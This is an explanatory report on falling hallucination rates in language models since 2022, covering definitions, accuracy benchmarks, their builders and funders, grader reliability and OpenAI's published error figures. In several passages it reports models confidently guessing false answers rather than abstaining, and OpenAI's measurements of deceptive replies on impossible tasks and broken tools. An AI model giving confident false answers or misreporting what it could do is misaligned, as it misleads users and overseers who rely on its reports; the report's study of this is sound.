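# Why language models hallucinate less than in 2022: the parts played by commercial pressure, academic benchmarks and safety-funded research

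## What is a hallucination, and what is claimed about markets reducing it?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting which word comes next, a skill it has learned from a very large body of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, introduced such a model to the general public. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are among its best-known rivals. All of them sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as they state facts, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations.

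In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the OpenAI computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, from three universities and three different years, and no title or year was right. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, and never abstained, meaning it never replied that it did not know.

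A hallucination is a confident, plausible statement by a language model that is false or that its sources do not support.

### Errors about the world and errors about a document

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes *intrinsic* from *extrinsic* hallucinations. In its example of an intrinsic hallucination, a model summarizes a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary claims that the agency rejected it. The summary contradicts the text the model was given. In its example of an extrinsic hallucination, a model writes that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885. No such animal ever lived, and the model was given no text that contradicts the claim.

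The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), which appeared some months before ChatGPT, treats it as the opposite of faithfulness to a supplied source. That suited programs that turned one text into another, but when people began asking chatbots open questions, there was often no source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) therefore regrouped the errors into failures of factuality, where a statement conflicts with the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it conflicts with the instructions or the supplied text. Researchers still disagree about the term. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), some would keep it for answers that depart from the evidence the model was supposed to use, and would treat factual error separately.

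This matters for measurement because the same sentence can pass one standard and fail the other. Repeating a mistake in a document is faithful to the document but false, while adding a true fact that the document lacks is accurate but unfaithful. OpenAI's definition, plausible but false statements, is closer to the standard of factual truth, which is probably what most customers have in mind. A law firm that asks for a summary of a contract, though, cares mostly about whether the summary matches the contract.

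How a company deploys a model also affects which kinds of error it makes. In a *closed-book* setting, the model answers from what it learned in training. With *retrieval*, software first fetches documents or web pages and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval can supply a fact the model never learned, but it can also supply a bad page, or a good page that the model misreads. Some errors about the world are therefore replaced by errors in finding or reading documents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety and performance report for its GPT-5 models, ChatGPT has web browsing switched on by default, while many requests from outside developers' software do not use it, so the same model can be much more accurate in one setting than in the other.

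### Where in its making a model's accuracy can change

In *pretraining*, one stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text that nobody has labelled true or false. It almost always gets recurring patterns, such as spelling, right. Arbitrary facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model learns them only if it sees them often enough to retain them.

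Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a lower bound. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then use the pretrained model as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and test this judge on an even mix of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. They prove that

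error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and they argue that it is small after ordinary pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since every right date has 364 wrong ones. If the training text contains nothing that separates the right date from the others, the judge does little better than a coin toss, its error rate comes close to one half, and the bound on the model comes close to certain error. A related result is easier to use. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

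The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, so cleaner data alone will not remove the problem. But it applies to the model at the end of pretraining. A program that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

*Post-training* is further training with example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards. At this stage a company can teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, or to guess, which most tests of ability reward. OpenAI, for example, gave its larger GPT-5 reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded answers that acknowledged this.

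When building the product, the company then decides whether the model can search the web, which model handles which question, and what filters check the reply. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, acknowledges that filters and web search improve accuracy but finds that hallucinations persist.

These stages affect the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently. More pretraining mostly gives the model more facts, so it gets more answers right. Training to abstain mostly replaces wrong answers with admissions of ignorance, while search lets the model look up what it would otherwise have to remember. Deciding who deserves credit for a fall in hallucination therefore requires knowing which of these numbers changed, and measures of hallucination differ a good deal in which changes they detect.

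### Three ways to score the same answers

When a question has one short right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the *error rate* is the share that it gets wrong. The *share of misses answered wrongly* is the proportion of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

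*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The newer model's accuracy was two points lower, but its error rate was 49 points lower. Of the questions it did not get right, the older model gave false answers to about 99% (75 of every 76), compared with about 33% (26 of every 78) for the newer one. The newer model has no more knowledge than the older one, and perhaps slightly less, but it abstains far more often when it lacks the answer.

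The system card gives the accuracy and error rate for seven models, all without web access. The other columns below are calculated from those rounded figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of misses answered wrongly | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | +15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | +8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% | −1 |
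| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% | −8 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% | −20 |

The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, is the least accurate of the seven, yet it gives far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o. Which of the two is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the last column applies and GPT-4o scores higher. If it does three times as much harm, nano scores higher (11 − 93 = −82, against 44 − 156 = −112).

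The phrase "hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI uses it in the SimpleQA results for the error rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. This second measure can mislead, because a model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly would have a "hallucination rate" of 100%. The company's *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced its test of difficult factual questions, reported a different leader on each of three measures. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest accuracy. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' definition, which the announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another. Claude 4.1 Opus led on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

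Longer answers need another method, since a biography may contain thirty statements of which one is false. Researchers report either a *claim-level error rate*, the share of individual factual claims that are false, or the share of responses that contain an error. On a sample representing real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing available, OpenAI found that gpt-5-main's share of false claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and its share of responses with at least one major error was 44% lower. On SimpleQA, its error rate was only about a tenth lower, at 47% against 52%. On the same three measures, gpt-5-thinking's rates were 65%, 78% and roughly 13% lower than o3's. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the real-conversation figures rely on grading by another language model, whose judgments matched those of human checkers on 75% of claims. Even if the figures are accurate, they give widely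 different estimates of how much one generation of models improved on the last.

### The claim about buyers

People who work on AI safety often distinguish problems that customers will force companies to solve from those they won't. Hallucination plausibly belongs in the first group, because false answers embarrass the seller and make the product less useful, and customers can in principle catch them. The claim tested here is that buyers penalize companies for false answers, so AI companies would have reduced them without outside help.

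This combines two claims, and the second is much stronger. Commercial pressure may have pushed companies to work on hallucination while the tests and techniques they used came from elsewhere. We have to estimate each party's *counterfactual contribution*, meaning what its work added beyond what would have happened without it. If a university group published a method in 2023 that a company would have found for itself in 2024, the group's contribution was to make the method available a year earlier.

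There are reasons to doubt even the weaker half. Buyers can only punish errors they notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries slip past, and that users may check less as the tools improve. Buyers may also want the wrong thing. The AI researcher Wei Xing, quoted in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, argues that consumers want "confident answers to any question", and the article adds that a quick guess costs less to produce than a careful reply. Such preferences could influence GPT-5 through the software that chooses which model handles a question. According to OpenAI's system card, that software learns continuously from users' preferences and their switching between models, as well as from measured correctness. In Astral Codex Ten's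 *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander says companies reduce the rate to "acceptable" levels in post-training and then release the model. If that is right, the market determines how far companies reduce hallucinations as well as whether they do, and they may stop at a rate that a doctor or a judge would not accept.

Evidence for the claim would include falls in the errors that paying customers meet, and signs that companies acted because they were losing sales or facing lawsuits. The claim would also be stronger if the methods that worked came from product teams, or if companies with no connection to safety research improved just as much. Evidence against it would include improvement that depended on outside tests or methods, or that stalled where users stop noticing errors. Gains from larger models are harder to classify, because larger models tend to know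 more and so become more accurate even if nobody is trying to reduce hallucination. Those gains come from commercial investment but are hardly a response to complaints about false answers, and Artificial Analysis found that larger models were not always more reliable.

Credit for reducing hallucination could go to AI companies, universities, and funders who give philanthropic or public money specifically to reduce risks from AI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold research that makes their systems more useful, as work on hallucination does. Counting papers will therefore tend to understate what companies did. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that commercial incentives may discourage companies from studying or publicising findings that would hurt their products, so the record of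 failures may be incomplete too.

These groups also overlap. Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, had support from the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science. Neither grant was safety funding. A company may also publish a paper because customers wanted the work, or because employees who joined out of concern about AI wanted to do it. For example, researchers at Anthropic pioneered the study of "model organisms", models deliberately given a dangerous trait so that it can be examined, although *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* judges that such work seems to run against AI companies' incentives in general.

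## Who built the tests of factual accuracy, and did AI companies use them?

University researchers built the best-known test of long answers, and AI companies built most of the others. Companies have since published scores on one another's tests and copied methods from them. There is much less evidence that they trained their models to do well on any particular test.

### Long answers, claim by claim

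Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a procedure for scoring long answers claim by claim. It has four steps:

1. Ask a model for a biography of someone who has a Wikipedia page, and set aside replies in which the model abstains.
2. Split each remaining reply into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information.
3. Compare each atomic fact with Wikipedia and label it supported, unsupported or irrelevant.
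4. Divide the number of supported facts by the number of all facts.

For a reply y, that gives

f(y) = supported atomic facts in y ÷ all atomic facts in y

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the replies in which it gave an answer. What remains after subtracting the score from 100% is roughly a claim-level error rate, if one is willing to treat a statement that Wikipedia does not support as false.

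The researchers first did this by hand for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, drafted the split of each biography into atomic facts, and freelancers corrected it. Other freelancers then checked the facts against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on which model wrote them, and each biography cost about $4 to check.

The score rewards a model for saying less, which is a known weakness. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that gets its facts right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession. A model that abstains whenever a person is obscure also does well, because the score excludes abstentions. The researchers recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of facts per reply next to the score.

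LongFact, which came mostly from Google DeepMind in 2024, extends the idea beyond biographies. A language model wrote its questions, which ask for detailed answers about specific things, such as a person or place, or about broad concepts. Wikipedia covers these topics unevenly, so LongFact's checker, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), searches the web for evidence instead.

### Short questions, and questions without an answer

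*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time. Short answers are easy to grade, and most of the work goes into writing and checking the questions. Human trainers wrote the questions for OpenAI, and could keep one only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the question was kept only if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the researchers used the mismatches to estimate that about 3% of the set was faulty, usually because a question was ambiguous or reputable sources disagreed.

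ChatGPT compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, so a reply that names the right footballer but adds that another player may have scored too is marked incorrect.

Wei and colleagues offered two ways to turn the three grades into one number. The first is an average (the harmonic mean) of the share of correct answers among all questions and the share among attempted questions. Adam Kalai, who later led OpenAI's paper on why models hallucinate, pointed out to them that under this score a model scoring below 50% gains by guessing whenever it is at least half sure. The second gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p for a wrong one. With p = 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right, and none of the models they tested did.

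Every SimpleQA question has an answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether models notice when a question has none. In one of their examples, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They added three of their own by taking popular mathematics and science tests and deleting information that the questions depend on. The result contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

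- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training
- questions of personal opinion
- questions whose context lacks a necessary detail
- questions whose intent is unclear

The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Pointing out the false premise or the missing detail counts as abstaining, so a helpful reply can earn credit.

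### Google's FACTS suite

Google built a test for cases like the law firm's contract, where the answer has to match a document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,719 requests, each with a document attached, and told them to use only that document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine, law and retail. Scoring is stricter than in FActScore, since one unsupported claim fails the whole response. A response also fails if it dodges the request. For example, a model gets no credit if it is given a company's financial report, asked why revenue fell, and answers only that the company faced challenges, even if that is true.

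Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, added three more tests:

- **Images:** about 1,500 questions about pictures, for which people wrote lists of the facts a good answer must contain.
- **Closed-book questions:** 2,104 questions on subjects that many users had shown interest in. Wikipedia has the answers, but five openly available models all failed to give them.
- **Search:** 1,884 questions that usually take several look-ups, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model uses the same search engine.

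Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and keeps roughly half of the questions private, which makes it harder for a company to train on them.

The headline FACTS score averages the four accuracies, so on the closed-book and search questions an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under plain accuracy, and they separately report how often models abstain.

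All these tests, except for the FACTS average, test short and long answers separately. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) points out that separate testing doesn't show whether a model gives the same answer to the same question in both settings, and proposes asking five short questions separately and then all at once. There is some reason to expect a difference, because Min and colleagues found more errors in the later part of a biography than in the earlier part. Good results on one-line answers may therefore overstate the accuracy of a model that mostly writes long ones.

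### Who built and paid for them

| Test | Contents | Builders' employers and stated funding |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (May 2023) | Biographies of 183 people checked by hand, and of 500 more checked by machine | University of Washington, University of Massachusetts Amherst, Allen Institute for AI, Meta. Funded by the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, the defence research agency DARPA, an Allen Distinguished Award and gifts from the Allen Institute |
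| LongFact (2024) | Open-ended questions about objects and concepts | Mostly Google DeepMind |
| SimpleQA (November 2024) | 4,326 short questions | OpenAI; no outside funder named |
| AbstentionBench (June 2025) | More than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets | Meta; no outside funder named |
| FACTS (January and December 2025) | 7,229 questions in four tests | Google, including Kaggle; no outside funder named |

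FActScore is the only one of the five tests with substantial public funding, though three of its nine researchers worked wholly or partly for Meta. Google and the bank J.P. Morgan also funded fellowships for its two lead researchers. The paper's acknowledgements mention no AI safety fund. TruthfulQA, an older test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, has closer ties to safety research.

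AbstentionBench is less of a company product than it appears in the table, because other research groups had already written most of its questions. Meta's researchers selected the datasets, put them into a common format and supplied a single grading method. FActScore also draws on earlier academic work. The idea of splitting a text into small units of content goes back at least to 2004, when researchers used it to judge summaries.

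### Scores, methods and training targets

A company can publish its model's score on a test, copy the test's method, or train the model to do well on it. Training would be the strongest evidence that a test reduced hallucination, but it is the hardest of the three to document.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card shows the company publishing scores on factual accuracy tests and copying their methods. OpenAI took prompts from LongFact and FActScore and had its o3 model list every relevant factual claim in each reply. Other instances of o3 then received the claims in groups of ten, searched the web up to three times per claim and marked each one true, false or unsure. The card credits FActScore and LongFact for the practice of reporting claim-level error rates. OpenAI replaced Wikipedia with the open web, as SAFE had done, and freelancers with o3. The card also reports scores on SimpleQA and on AbstentionBench,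 which OpenAI adopted within about two months of its release.

Anthropic has used tests from its competitors. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the company reported results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of OpenAI's test, and on ECLeKTic, a set of multilingual questions from Google. It also used its own test, 100Q-Hard, and AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis.

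Google copied from OpenAI too, when Cheng and colleagues graded their closed-book test with SimpleQA's scheme and added a fourth grade for cases in which the grader is unsure. They report scores for Google's Gemini models alongside its rivals' models. Meta contributed mainly by building tests, although Kirichenko and colleagues also found that Meta's own larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than the smallest.

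There is less evidence that companies used these tests in training. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI writes that reducing factual errors was one of its focuses in training the model, especially on complex, open-ended questions, and that it therefore added the LongFact and FActScore evaluations. On this account, OpenAI set the goal first and used the public tests to measure progress towards it. OpenAI also states that it scored the model's replies for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, and used the scores as a reward in training. It makes no such statement about any of the public tests of factual accuracy.

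The results fit this reading. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks, including coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle, tasks with broken tools and requests with something missing, such as an image. On OpenAI's own test with broken browsing tools, the share of deceptive replies fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for gpt-5-thinking. On questions about images that OpenAI had removed, it fell from 87% to 9%. Recall on AbstentionBench rose only from 44% to 53%. One would expect a larger gain if OpenAI had trained against AbstentionBench, though AbstentionBench may simply be harder, since it covers many more kinds of question.

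Both companies present this work as safety work. OpenAI reports hallucinations under "Observed Safety Challenges and Evaluations" in the card, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists honesty assessments among its safety evaluations. The safety label is weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI's SimpleQA paper also describes hallucinations as one of the major barriers to wider adoption of language models.

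### How far to trust the graders

Checking thousands of long answers by hand for every new model is too expensive, so all these tests now use language models as graders. How well that works depends mostly on the task.

Comparing a short reply with a known answer is easy. Wei and colleagues read 300 SimpleQA replies and disagreed with the automated grader on two. Recognising an abstention is somewhat harder. AbstentionBench's grader, a small Llama model, matched human labels 88% of the time.

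Checking whether a long answer sticks to a document is harder still. Google had people label 320 such responses, of which about 79% were accurate. Cheng and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, and their verdicts matched the human labels on 76% and 72% of responses. A judge that approved everything would have matched on 79% but would be useless, so Google reasonably chose its judges by a measure that gives accurate and inaccurate responses equal weight. Even so, going by the published figures, Gemini caught only about half of the inaccurate responses and GPT-5 about two-thirds. Grading methods designed for short answers also work poorly here. Jacovi and colleagues tried instructions modelled on SimpleQA's grader, and their three judges approved between 89% and 98% of the responses that contained an unsupported claim.

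A grader can also favour its own company's models. Jacovi and colleagues cite evidence that models prefer their own output, so they averaged scores from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judges. In the later suite, Gemini is the only judge of the closed-book and search questions, and Gemini models took the top two places overall. But Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini with a mixed panel of judges on the closed-book test and found the same rankings. They had also removed search questions that a Gemini model could answer without searching, which should, if anything, put Gemini at a disadvantage.

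Min and colleagues report that FActScore's automatic version estimates a model's score with an error of less than 2%, but that figure depends on choosing the best of several checkers for each model. The checker that was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity, a product that combines a language model with web search. A checker can also produce an accurate total while misjudging many individual facts. One built on ChatGPT judged individual facts better than the checker with the closest totals, but most of its mistakes were approvals of unsupported facts, which inflated its totals. The other checker's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

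Different checkers can give the same model very different scores. *FactBench* (2024), a test that uses the kinds of request people actually make, reports four scores for GPT-4o on one set of prompts: 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with FactBench's own checker and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. Claim-level error rates from different tests are therefore not comparable, and a rate means little unless the checker is named.

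Human checkers agreed 75% of the time with the model that graded OpenAI's test on real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to be right, because it found errors that the people had missed. This is plausible, since a model that searches the web for every claim may well check more thoroughly than a person. But OpenAI was judging its own grader, and its system card does not give the number of disagreements the company inspected or how often each side was right.

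An imperfect grader can still detect improvement, though it may get the size wrong. Suppose a grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If a model's real claim-level error rate fell from 10% to 5%, the grader would report a fall from 12.5% to 8.75%, a reduction of only 30% instead of 50%. A constant rate of false alarms therefore makes progress look smaller than it is. The greater danger for OpenAI's comparisons is a grader that treats the two models differently, for instance because the newer one phrases its mistakes more persuasively, which would make progress look larger. In the public tests, o3 graded its own replies as well as its successor's, and any preference for its own would probably make the improvement look smaller.

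### What each side supplied

Academic researchers supplied a unit for measuring factual accuracy and a published way to apply it. Before FActScore, tests of long answers often judged whole sentences, although 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues instead scored each atomic fact, meaning a single piece of information. They showed that the scoring could be automated at a fraction of the cost, and they released the code. Others have since rebuilt FActScore, for example as the open-source *OpenFActScore* (2025). When OpenAI wanted to show outsiders that GPT-5 made fewer errors in long answers, a public set of prompts and a recognised score were already available.

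It's less clear that OpenAI needed them to make the improvement. Its test on production conversations also counts false claims, and the card does not credit that test to anyone else. Splitting an answer into claims is a fairly simple idea that OpenAI, with its resources, would probably have come up with on its own. FActScore also depended on companies' products, since it used InstructGPT for the first split into claims and ChatGPT as one of the checkers.

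Companies built their own tests where the public ones had become too easy or did not resemble their customers' questions. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI made SimpleQA because models had become too good at older question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. OpenAI also built PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people. The most commercially relevant tests use data that universities don't have. Aigazine, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts that mimic ChatGPT conversations, using a grader that could search the web. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of sourced claims, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor on medical, legal and financial questions, and on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error.

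That last test is direct evidence that user complaints influence what OpenAI measures. But nobody outside the company can repeat it, and its design may exaggerate progress. If most of the flagged errors came from the old model, a new model that makes just as many mistakes overall would still look better, because its mistakes would fall on different questions.

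## How far did hallucination rates fall between 2022 and 2025, and since?

Hallucination rates fell considerably between 2024 and 2025 when models could search the web, which is how most people use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, about 21% of GPT-4o's replies to ordinary requests contained a major factual error, compared with 12% for its successor gpt-5-main and 5% for gpt-5-thinking, which takes longer to answer. Models answering from memory improved much less, and part of the progress OpenAI announced in August 2025 only reversed a rise in hallucination that came with its o3 model a few months earlier.

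The table lists the main comparisons from OpenAI's documents since then. The graders were language models. A dash marks a detail missing from the announcement or press report.

| Published | Newer model (older model) | What OpenAI counted | Web search | Older | Newer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | gpt-5-main (GPT-4o) | False claims, ordinary conversations | On | 12.9% | 9.6% | −26% |
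| Aug 2025 | gpt-5-main (GPT-4o) | Replies with a major error, ordinary conversations | On | 20.6% | 11.6% | −44% |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-5-thinking (o3) | Replies with a major error, ordinary conversations | On | 22% | 4.8% | −78% |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-5-thinking (o3) | Wrong answers, SimpleQA | Off | 46% | 40% | −13% |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking (GPT-5 Thinking) | Replies with an error, ordinary conversations | On | 7.3% | 8.8% | +21% |
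| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking (GPT-5 Thinking) | Replies with an error, ordinary conversations | Off | 16.8% | 12.7% | −24% |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (GPT-5.1 Thinking) | Replies with an error, ordinary conversations | On | 8.8% | 6.1% | −31% |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (GPT-5.1 Thinking) | Replies with an error, ordinary conversations | Off | 12.7% | 12.0% | −6% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (GPT-5.3 Instant) | False claims, hard medical, legal and financial requests | – | – | – | −52.5% |
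| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (GPT-5.3 Instant) | False claims, conversations that users had flagged | – | – | – | −37.3% |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol) | "Hallucination rate", test not named | – | 12.2% | 4.2% | −66% |

### From the first ChatGPT to GPT-4o

Tests of factual accuracy stop being useful over time, and nobody can convert a score on one test into a score on its replacement. OpenAI also tends to compare a new model with the one it replaces. It compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, but not with the 2022 version of ChatGPT.

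The biographies in FActScore allow the closest comparison across these years. In 2023 Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In 2025 OpenAI had GPT-4o write biographies from the same test, without search, and its grader judged 5.6% of the claims false. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The first counts sentences, which is harsher than counting claims because a single unsupported detail counts against a whole sentence. Min and colleagues also checked only against Wikipedia, while OpenAI's grader could look anywhere on the web. The choice of checker can matter a great deal, as in FactBench, where one set of GPT-4o's answers scored from 57% to 87% depending on the method. Biographies almost certainly became more accurate, but we can't work out by how much from these figures.

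Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has scored models from GPT-4 onwards by giving them texts to summarise and counting the summaries that contain something the text does not support. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives rates of 1.8% for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, 1.69% for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.4% for GPT-5, which did slightly worse than GPT-4.5. The rate fell by about a fifth in nearly two and a half years, and hardly changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

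Even the fall of a fifth may be partly due to chance. On a test of 1,000 summaries, rates of 1.8% and 1.4% would mean 18 and 14 summaries with hallucinations, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would be a single summary.

OpenAI's figures for the same two models look very different, with 44% fewer replies containing a major error, but the two results are compatible. Vectara tests whether a model's summary is faithful to a document it has been given. GPT-4 already got more than 98% of these summaries right, so later models had little room to improve. The test doesn't measure whether a model knows more, finds better web pages or admits ignorance more often, which is where one would expect newer models to improve. People who use ChatGPT mainly to summarise short texts probably noticed little change between 2023 and 2025, while those who ask it open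 questions had more reason to notice one.

### The rise in early 2025

OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, interrupted the improvement. On PersonQA, the company's in-house test, its first such models, o1 and o3-mini, hallucinated on 16% and 14.8% of questions, but o3 hallucinated on 33%. The smaller o4-mini reached 48%, which Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* notes is three times o1's rate. OpenAI partly attributed the increase to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, but said it needed more research to understand the trend.

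The rise did not appear on every test. On SimpleQA, o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, 46% against 52%, because it answered more questions correctly. On long answers, it made far more errors than GPT-4o. The next table gives claim-level error rates for seven models on two kinds of LongFact question and on FActScore's biographies. OpenAI ran the five reasoning models again with web search.

| Model | Concepts, no search | Objects, no search | Biographies, no search | Concepts, search | Objects, search | Biographies, search |
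|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | – | – | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | – | – | – |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

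OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on all three sets, with or without search, and the table confirms this. But the comparison omits GPT-4o, which was released more than a year before GPT-5. On questions about objects, the error rate was 1.1% for GPT-4o, 7.9% for o3 and 1.4% for gpt-5-thinking, so by this measure the whole improvement over o3 reversed an earlier rise. Questions about concepts show the same pattern. On biographies, gpt-5-thinking's 3.7% is about a third lower than GPT-4o's 5.6%, but around nine-tenths of the fall from o3's 24.2% also reversed an earlier rise.

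OpenAI presents its fast model, gpt-5-main, as the successor to GPT-4o, but it did no better on these prompts. Without a search engine, the two were nearly level on LongFact, and gpt-5-main made more errors in biographies (6.9% against 5.6%). With a search engine, o3 got about as many biographical claims wrong as GPT-4o did without one.

A model can have a low claim-level error rate without knowing much. gpt-5-thinking-mini answers far fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking, yet each got 3.7% of its claims wrong in biographies. Presumably the smaller model wrote less or declined to write about obscure people. Its predecessor, o4-mini, got 38% wrong. This drop is larger than any among the big models, and it is a great improvement for readers who prefer a sparse biography to a false one.

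### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's test on ordinary conversations, with search available, suggests that GPT-5's headline gains were not mostly an effect of choosing o3 as the baseline, though readers need the underlying rates as well as the percentage changes to see this.

Some press reports of those rates confuse the share of claims that are false with the share of replies that contain a major error. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gives 9.6% for GPT-5 and 12.9% for GPT-4o, which matches the 26% fall in false claims that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-main. The article infers that roughly one reply in ten could contain a hallucination, but 9.6% is a share of claims, and one reply contains many claims. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* attaches the 26% and 65% reductions in false claims to rates of 11.6% against 20.6% for GPT-4o, and 4.8% against 22% for o3. Those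 differences are reductions of 44% and 78%, which OpenAI reported for replies with at least one major error.

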